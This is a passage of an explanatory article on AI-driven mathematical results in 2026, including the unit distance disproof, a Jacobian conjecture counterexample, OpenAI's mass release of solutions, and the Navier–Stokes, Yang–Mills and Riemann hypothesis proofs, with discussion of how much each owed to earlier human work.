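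The model found arrangements of n points in the plane with more than n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and comments from nine mathematicians.

The construction starts from the Gaussian integers, which also appeared in the proof about sums of two squares. The points of Erdős's grid are Gaussian integers, and a prime such as 17 splits there into one pair of factors, 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i). Now suppose we add √2 to the number system. Then 17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2), and both factors split again. For instance,

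5 + 2√2 = (1 + √2 + i√2)(1 + √2 − i√2).

So 17 now has two pairs of factors. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number of size √17, and there are four ways to choose the factors instead of two. A suitable number system with f pairs gives 2^f ways. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, while the model used larger and larger number systems with the same primes. Some choices of factors don't correspond to an actual number, because factorization into primes isn't always unique, as with √−5. The pigeonhole principle shows that enough numbers of the right size still exist.

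The numbers in the larger systems lie too densely in the plane to form a grid. But each number comes in f versions, such as the two we get by writing √2 or −√2. If we use all of them as coordinates, the numbers form a grid in a space with f times as many dimensions as the plane. The construction projects the grid points in a bounded region of that space onto the plane.

Suppose this gives n = A^f points, each with about B^f neighbours, where A and B stay fixed as f grows and B > 1. Then there are about n × B^f / 2 pairs, and B^f is a fixed power of n. If A were a million and B were 10, there would be about n^(7/6) pairs. The actual values of A and B are much less favourable, and the exponent in the simplified proof is only about 1 + 6 × 10^(−38). *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* reports that Will Sawin of Princeton University has raised the exponent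 to 1.014.

In most sequences of number systems, A and B would not stay fixed, so the proof relies on special sequences called infinite class field towers, which Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown to exist. These towers belong to algebraic number theory, and other mathematicians had already used them to design codes and pack spheres. The complete proof takes a few pages, and a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory can follow it.

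### Why people missed it

The unit distance result is a single construction made from existing theory. Bloom says that finding it would have required a mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough about class field towers.

Sawin explains why few people would have expected other number systems to help. Any fixed system gives essentially the same bound as the Gaussian integers when the grid is enlarged as Erdős did. Only a sequence of growing systems does better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but he didn't pursue the idea because such constructions often fail and take a long time to work through. He suggests that AI has an advantage because it can keep working on such difficult constructions without getting overwhelmed.

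Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof he suggests roughly three: look for a counterexample, generalize Erdős's grid, and let the number systems grow while the primes stay small. Someone without hints can try every possible series. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, there are 2^k series, about a thousand for k = 10 and a trillion for k = 40. In the earlier calculation about plans, this corresponds to a share q of workable plans of about 1/2^k. A machine that can try many series quickly can therefore find proofs that need few hints, even if it plans no better than people do.

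On this measure, Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof is much simpler than Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances, which used several surprising ideas. He had at first misunderstood the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine getting lucky with one. But he expected that AI would soon produce solutions that were harder to explain away.

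Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. He read its reasoning and saw that it quickly tried ideas from many areas, mostly in search of a counterexample, and then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. He concludes that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who wrote the commentary could have found the counterexample themselves in about the time they spent studying it. But without the model's proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

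Techniques related to the construction solved other important problems within days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Bloom notes that the construction adds no new geometric tools or structural results, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. It is therefore not a new framework, though it showed that an existing one applies to geometry.

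### The Jacobian conjecture

In July an AI helped to find another counterexample, this one to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, where each new number is a polynomial in the old ones. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is not 0 at a point, we can undo the map near that point. The Jacobian conjecture states that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

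The conjecture usually dates from 1939, but *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces it to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It turns (x, y, z) into (a, b, c), where

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

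c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives a short check. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

The formulas look arbitrary, but we can understand them by using a, b and c as coefficients of the cubic polynomial

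cT³ − 2T² + bT − 2a.

Substituting the formulas shows that T = y + 1/x is a root of this cubic whenever x is not 0, and that the cubic's slope there is 2/x. An input therefore amounts to a cubic with one of its roots marked, while the output is the cubic without the mark. For example, a = 1, b = 11/3 and c = 1/3 give a third of (T − 1)(T − 2)(T − 3). This cubic has three roots, so three inputs lead to the same output. Yet we can still undo the map locally. The slope 2/x is never 0, so the marked root is never a double root, and such a root moves smoothly when the coefficients change. (When x = 0, c is 0 as well, and the marked root is at infinity.)

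*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) reports that Andy Jiang, also with the help of AI, posted a geometric explanation the day after the announcement. Geometers were puzzled about why the inputs form an ordinary three-dimensional space, since it isn't obvious that three numbers x, y and z can describe every cubic with a marked root exactly once.

Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easier than solving an olympiad problem, and nearly all the difficulty was in finding it. In a July 2026 blog post, "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", Tao called it extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Like the unit distance result, it is a single construction. It required proving hardly any lemmas, so it is poor evidence that AI advances by proving them.

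The counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture didn't require a new framework either. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (September 2026) how someone could have found one with very elementary mathematics, though he already knew that one existed. He remarks that it wasn't at all clear how Alpöge had found his, so we can't tell how much of the idea came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

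Knowing that the Jacobian conjecture was false made further discoveries easier. For *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (July 2026), the author told ChatGPT this and asked whether the related Gaussian moments conjecture might therefore have a small counterexample. ChatGPT found one in four variables with no further help, and Claude then found one in three. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes maps in any dimension above two for which a typical output comes from as many inputs as one likes. The Jacobian conjecture is still open for two variables.

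### 372 results in one day

On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three Erdős problems, from an unreleased model called Astra. One of the ten results answered a question about quantum games that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen says in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and goes further with tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew collectively. A month before the announcement, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress.

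A far larger release followed on October 6, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute. It very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. In those cases, nobody gave the model a plan beyond what it could find in the literature.

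The 372 results amount to 9 percent of the 4,000 problems posed. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of all the problems, and another 27 percent of the results as solutions of special cases. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of compute per result.

Only 78 of the results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. In the data that Jin and colleagues collected between March and August, the share was 35 percent. The two collections are too different to show a trend, but the October figure counts against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by stumbling on counterexamples.

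The other 79 percent still include constructions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mentions faster methods for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. A faster method is a construction, even though it proves a positive statement. So we can't infer from the share of counterexamples how many solutions depended on one unexpected object.

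### Old tricks and a new code

Roman Sauer recognized his own work in the release. In his reaction, collected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. The trick and both papers appear in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says "could not be farther apart".

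A model can easily try a trick of this kind on new problems, as it can the principle of choosing at random. Sauer still calls the two solutions deeply creative, because it took insight to see that the trick applied to either problem.

The most famous number theory result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge that narrows further up the strip. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann theorem, which states that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the theorem excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

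The theorem limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the error there is at most about 10^21, ignoring slower-growing factors. The full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, reduces this bound to about 10^12.

Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari, in a digest that Leech and colleagues quote, calls it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the Riemann hypothesis. The 199-page proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The proof looks more like a long argument built from known parts than a new framework, so it is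 good evidence that recombining known ideas can take AI further than experts expected. It would be stronger evidence if those experts had said beforehand that the theorem needed a new framework.

The quasi-Riemann theorem is also weak evidence of what AI can do with three hours of compute. OpenAI says the theorem did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computation.

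Another result settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. The answer can depend on which numbers we allow. For example, 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm works for whole numbers. They tried to extend this to fractions by looking for a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody found one. Such a formula would turn any algorithm for fractions into one for whole numbers, which can't exist.

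The model's 62-page proof avoids that approach and shows that no algorithm exists for fractions either. It relies on two other new theorems from the release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity, the property at the centre of Wiles's proof. Both are substantial research results, so this proof breaks down into parts that are far harder than competition problems. It isn't clear whether the model proved them to solve Hilbert's problem or had already proved them for other reasons. A mistake in either would also invalidate the proof about Hilbert's problem.

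The best candidate for a new concept is the code used in the model's proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a few spot checks will reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She had expected an existing, more natural code to work, and still thinks it might.

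A new code is more than a routine step, but we can't call it a framework until people use it for something else. That may take a while, because Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper also cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have since invited mathematicians to help rewrite them. The rewritten proofs may make some solutions look more routine and others more original.

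### Failures and withdrawn papers

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. People or other AI models have to check the remaining results, of which there are more than 200. Even if several more proofs turned out to be wrong, most of the results in the release would still hold.

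Selection is a bigger problem for judging what kinds of mathematics AI can do. Henry Wilton complained to Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not shared how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of about 4,000 problems gives an overall success rate, but without a list of the failures we can't compare them with the successes. If half of the 4,000 problems needed only known tools and half needed a new framework, a model that solved 18 percent of the first half and none of the second would have almost exactly the success rate OpenAI reported.

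Even less information is available about earlier announcements. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged in August that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passed on a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) that the ten August results came from about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of about 2 percent.

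AI's failure to solve a problem one month is also little evidence that it will fail the next. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, had often tried and failed to settle a question about Thompson's group F with ChatGPT. The October release settled it, along with almost all the other major open problems in Wu's field, though not the Whitehead conjecture. If OpenAI published the problems its models fail to solve, mathematicians could see whether the difficult ones have something in common, such as the lack of a suitable theory.

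### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a count from December, avoids part of this selection problem because it starts from a list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them, and not from the companies' successes. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

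Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. By this measure, Gowers's relief in May had little basis by December, because AI was mostly proving positive results, as people do.

The count can't show how many of the 32 solutions needed new concepts, because djbinder ranks problems by fame, not difficulty. Ranking by fame also favours problems with a name and a precise statement, which are the easiest to give to a model. As Nicholas Williams pointed out to Proofs and Prompts, mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, and people had already done that for every problem on the list.

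The 68 remaining problems may be a better test of the framework argument. AI companies have presumably tried many of them. If their models solve these too without new theory, it will be hard to argue that famous problems usually need it.

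## Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills: what earlier human work supplied

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's models solved one Millennium Prize problem and half of another. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven prize problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. Both solutions led to disputes about how much they owed to earlier human work. Whether OpenAI gave people enough credit and what its models could do are separate questions, but both depend partly on where the plans for the proofs came from.

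### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the velocity at each point and p is the pressure, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇·u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law. Its first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, the term with ν accounts for viscosity (friction within the fluid), and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume.

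Viscosity evens out differences in speed, but nobody knew whether it always does so fast enough to keep a smooth flow smooth. The official prize problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves it. Statements A and B are that without an outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth forever. Statements C and D are that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. (A and C concern infinite space, B and D a space that repeats in every direction.)

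OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, announced a proof of statements C and D, with a version in Lean. A smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's greatest speed grows without bound as t approaches 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. This settles the official problem, but it doesn't show that a fluid can do the same without an outside force. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends the institute's "unhurried" evaluation, which requires people to understand a proof as well as verify it.

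### How the construction works

Any smooth, volume-preserving flow satisfies the equations for some force f, because we can define f as the left side of the first equation. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that the difficulty is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth.

A much simpler equation shows how this can happen:

u′ = u² − u + f.

Here u² makes the speed grow and −u acts as friction. The function u = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, but it needs the force u′ − u² + u = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite too. If we add 1/2 to u, which is a tiny change compared with the speed near t = 1, the terms that become infinite cancel and the force is just 1/4.

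OpenAI's proof corrects a shrinking vortex in a similar way. Let τ = 1 − t be the time left. The vortex's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The fluid's speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). When τ falls by a factor of 10,000, the fluid becomes about 100 times faster, but the vortex's volume falls by a factor of about a million. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the vortex's energy falls by a factor of about 100.

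The core of the vortex nearly satisfies the equations by itself, but joining it to the calmer fluid outside would require an infinite force in the ring-shaped region between them. To avoid this, the proof adds small waves, or pulses, in that region. The external force starts each pulse, the rotating flow amplifies it, and viscosity later damps it. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum it transports does not, just as sin x averages to 0 over a full cycle while sin² x averages to 1/2. The pulses are chosen so that the momentum they transport replaces the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove the remaining errors.

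Some steps of the proof are competition-style problems, such as showing that it is enough to treat viscosity 1. If u(x, t) is a suitable flow for viscosity 1, then √ν · u(x/√ν, t) is one for viscosity ν, because this rescaling (with a matching one for the pressure) multiplies every term of the equation by √ν. A student can check this in minutes. But the whole proof runs to more than 160 pages, and most of its lemmas make sense only after someone has thought of the vortex and its pulses. The vortex must also have a shape that lets two families of pulses supply exactly the missing momentum.

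### What the proof took from published work

The paper cites earlier human work for most of its methods.

| Part of the construction | Related work that the paper cites |
|---|---|
| A vortex described in coordinates that change scale with it | Albritton, Brué and Colombo used an unstable vortex of this kind to show that the same force can produce two different flows |
| How waves change as a moving fluid carries them along | Lifschitz and Hameiri; Friedlander and Vishik |
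| Growth and decay of the pulses | Billant and Gallaire's criterion for instability in rotating flows; Singh and Sridhar's exact waves in viscous fluids |
| Oscillations that supply missing momentum transport | Daneri and Székelyhidi, for fluids without viscosity |

It also cites Terence Tao's proof that an averaged version of the equations, with the same energy balance as the original, can blow up (reach infinite values in finite time). None of these works proves that the true equations can blow up under a smooth force. The AI seems to have adapted an existing framework, combining known methods in a new construction.

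The paper's review of previous work leaves out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with an outside force. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu describe a theorem by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa about a fluid in a porous medium such as sand. In their example, the initial density is smooth and the force is smooth in space, but the density and velocity change more and more steeply from point to point until the steepness becomes infinite.

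Tao (2026) explains their strategy, which is to repeatedly add small, localized, high-frequency waves to a flow. The existing flow amplifies the waves exponentially until they dominate, and the next, finer waves can then grow in the same way. For similar equations, the strategy had required a force that was not completely smooth.

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes follows a similar method. Both constructions use an outside force and let a large flow amplify small waves. But Tao notes that the small waves hardly affect the larger flow in the earlier approach, whereas OpenAI's vortex depends on their effect. This difference suggests that the AI did more than carry out the next step of an existing programme.

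The general direction was also publicly known. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post on his blog What's new, Tao wrote that experts widely expected blow-up to be possible with a smooth force, and even without one. An AI that had read the literature would have had good reason to try for a blow-up, but it still had to find a flow that worked.

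### How the agents divided the work

OpenAI says it started work on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Its agents used an internal model, still in training, that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI set them to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove the statement while others tried to disprove it.

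People also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blow-up that needs no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used its coding tool Codex to collect their most useful insights, and passed these on. The group that succeeded had received such guidance.

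That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the first formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be about a century of agent time. TNW reports that OpenAI puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

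Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input". This is misleading if "input" includes decisions about how to search, because people chose the easier problems, moved the agents and had the agents' insights combined. But people seem to have contributed little fluid dynamics. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in the subject. So the agents apparently proposed the mathematical plans. OpenAI has not said how many plans failed, so we can't estimate q, the share of plans that were workable.

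### A year of work by two mathematicians

The rumours came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent about a year privately collaborating to extend the programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster says the basic idea came neither from the two of them nor from a language model.

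Progress was slow at first. They studied the literature, improved preliminary results and obtained a blow-up for porous media with a smooth force. On August 15 they extended this result to the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids driven by differences in density. Lean verified the proof a week later. An AI had written the first version that Alpöge sent Buckmaster, who called it the most horrendous proof he had ever read. They were still rewriting it when they released their results on September 7, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

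So the rumour was wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem with an outside force, not Navier–Stokes. But the rumour may still have helped OpenAI by making a solution seem within reach. Buckmaster also suspected that OpenAI had learned which direction to take, since hardly anyone else was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth force. This is weak evidence by itself, because the official problem lists that version and OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions.

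A more serious concern is that the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It considered it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out.

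Three days later it gave a firmer answer. A spokesperson told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted the statement on Mastodon, asked about the work from before those two months. The Euler proof of August 15 falls within the two months, so if the statement is right, the system did not learn that proof from those prompts. The statement does not address whether the system learned anything from the earlier drafts.

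The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster accused Bubeck of pushing to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says they were discussing who might write a new version of OpenAI's proof, and that an Anthropic employee would have been a poor fit. He apologized for a remark about Buckmaster's career.

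We learn little from this about what the AI could do. If the model had learned everything in the pair's drafts, it would have had a blow-up for a fluid without viscosity, and perhaps one for a fluid with weakened viscosity, which Buckmaster believed they had but had not finished verifying. It would still have had to deal with full viscosity, which the pair had not done. If it learned nothing from the drafts, it went from the published literature to a complete proof in less than four days. That would be much better evidence that AI can find a plan, but the first case would also be an impressive piece of research.

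OpenAI acknowledges that the pair was first on the Euler problem with an outside force. The pair's methods may also lead to further results, and by November 20 Buckmaster had a public repository called *navier-stokes*.

### What it means for a quantum theory to exist

The physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first Yang–Mills theory in 1954 (4gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists use such theories to describe the forces between elementary particles, and the theories' predictions agree very well with experiments. But most of these predictions come from approximations, and nobody had proved that there is an exact mathematical theory behind them, which would mean constructing that theory.

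*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the prize problem, begins with the fact that in quantum mechanics a particle has no definite trajectory. Similarly, a quantum field has no definite history. One way to make predictions is to average over all possible histories. This is difficult because a field has a value at every point of space and time, so the average is over infinitely many variables at once.

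Physicists can avoid this by replacing space and time with a finite grid. They then have only finitely many variables, so the average makes sense. To get the real theory, they have to make the grid finer and larger without limit and show that the predictions converge.

A random walk shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a walker takes a step of length a, left or right at random, every s seconds. The typical distance from the start after one second is a/√s. This is 1 when a = 0.1 and s = 0.01, and still 1 when a = 0.01 and s = 0.0001. Shrinking the steps in this way gives a random motion in the limit. But if we choose s = a, the distance is about 0.32 for a = 0.1 and 0.01 for a = 0.0001, and in the limit the walker doesn't move.

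In Yang–Mills theory, one has to adjust the strength of the interaction as the grid becomes finer. Physicists have known how since 1973, when David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that the interaction gets weaker at short distances. A proof must then show that the limit exists, fits the principles of relativity and quantum mechanics, and still has interacting fields. The prize problem also requires proof of a mass gap, meaning that the energy of every state other than empty space is above some fixed positive amount. OpenAI's proof covers only existence, so it solves half of the problem.

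### What the committee found

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on October 26 as part of a larger set of claims about particle physics. OpenAI called the manuscripts a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organize the work of understanding them. Gross chairs the group for this result, according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*. Its four other members include Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem.

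The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026), *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. The committee began with the Lean version. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in their November 3 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

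This check turned out to be necessary. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was a bit too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. Formal statements can easily be too weak in this way. For example, a theory of particles that never interact would satisfy a statement that required only a quantum field theory obeying the usual general axioms. The committee wrote stronger tests and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the flaw was in the theorem's statement rather than in the construction.

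The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. The committee's statement doesn't name that work. One candidate is a series of papers from the 1980s in which Tadeusz Bałaban controlled Yang–Mills theory on finer and finer grids within a box of fixed size. Another is a 1993 paper by Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor, which constructed the theory in a limited volume. If the committee meant these, the AI's main contribution would be to extend the construction to infinite space and prove that all the required predictions have limits.

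The framework for Yang–Mills was therefore largely inherited. Physicists supplied the theory, the grid and the rule for adjusting the interaction, and Jaffe and Witten had set out what a proof had to establish. The committee's remark suggests that part of the construction was also inherited. So the Yang–Mills proof is weaker evidence that AI can find a plan than the Navier–Stokes proof is. But specialists had known the general approach for decades without completing it, so finishing the proof was far from routine.

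The committee has approved only this first submission. On November 25 it also released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, along with a list of known problems.

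## The Riemann hypothesis: who found the plan and who found the steps

The Riemann hypothesis is a better case than Navier–Stokes or Yang–Mills for separating the plan from the steps, because the mathematician who proved it with AI also described how the ideas came about. In the other two proofs, it is hard to trace each idea to its source. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and announced it in a four-page note on November 20, 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge released only Lean code and no paper.

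### What the hypothesis says about primes

The Riemann zeta function begins as a sum,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which has a definite value for every s above 1. For example, ζ(2) is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. This works, as Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The factor for 2 accounts for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the two gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once.

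In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

We can see what this means for primes without using complex numbers. Let Λ(n) be the natural logarithm of p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, so Λ(8) = log 2 and Λ(10) = 0. Let G(x) be the sum of Λ(n)(x/n − 1) over every n up to x, minus the main trend, x log x − (1 + γ)x, where γ is about 0.577. For x = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute 9.11 in total and the trend is 7.25, so G(10) is about 1.86.

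An illustrated online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, plots this quantity up to ten million, along with the band it must stay within if the hypothesis is true. The band is centred on log 2π, about 1.84, and extends roughly 0.046√x to either side. At x = 10 that allows a deviation of 0.15, and the actual deviation is 0.02.

A zero of the zeta function with real part β adds to G(x) a wave whose height grows like x^β. Zeros on the centre line, where β = 1/2, therefore produce waves of height about √x, and a zero with real part 0.6 would eventually produce much larger ones. At x = 10^100, the heights would be 10^50 and 10^60, apart from constant factors.

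### Stepanov's use of multiplicity

Alpöge's proof descends from an argument about equations in finite number systems. One such equation is y² + y = x³ − x², the elliptic curve that illustrated modularity in the history of Fermat's Last Theorem. It has 9 solutions modulo 7. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that the number of solutions to such an equation modulo a prime p differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 5.3 for p = 7. This bound is a version of the Riemann hypothesis for elliptic curves.

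In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove such bounds with little more than polynomials. A root of a polynomial can count more than once. For example, (T − 2)³(T − 5) has a root of multiplicity 3 at T = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots counted this way, so if it has a root of multiplicity m at every solution, there are at most d/m solutions.

Stepanov constructs a polynomial whose degree is not much more than m times the expected number of solutions. Dividing the degree by m gives the expected number plus an error of about p/m + m, apart from constant factors. For p near 10,000, the error is about 1,010 if m = 10, about 200 if m = 100, and about 1,010 if m = 1,000. The best choice is m ≈ √p, which makes the error about √p.

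A polynomial has a root of multiplicity at least m where it and its first m − 1 derivatives are all zero. But there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so it is unclear what multiplicity could mean in a problem about primes.

### From a toy setting to the primes

Alpöge says he was combining two quite different ideas from a toy setting, a simplified version of the problem used to try things out. The setting seems to be the finite number systems in which Stepanov worked, and one of the ideas seems to be Stepanov's.

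OpenAI's release of October 6 had shown that part of this idea could work for whole numbers. It included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist (Shepherd, 2026, *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*). These would be zeros, very close to 1, of Dirichlet L-functions. Such functions are relatives of the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. The result was redundant because, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the quasi-Riemann theorem in the same release excludes all zeros with real part above 7/8 for every Dirichlet L-function. But Alpöge recognized the proof's method as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity, in effect with multiplicity 1.

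The other idea is a new and very short proof of the hypothesis for finite number systems, which André Weil and Pierre Deligne had originally proved with far more theory. In outline, it calculates one quantity in two ways and gets

qN = M^k + R.

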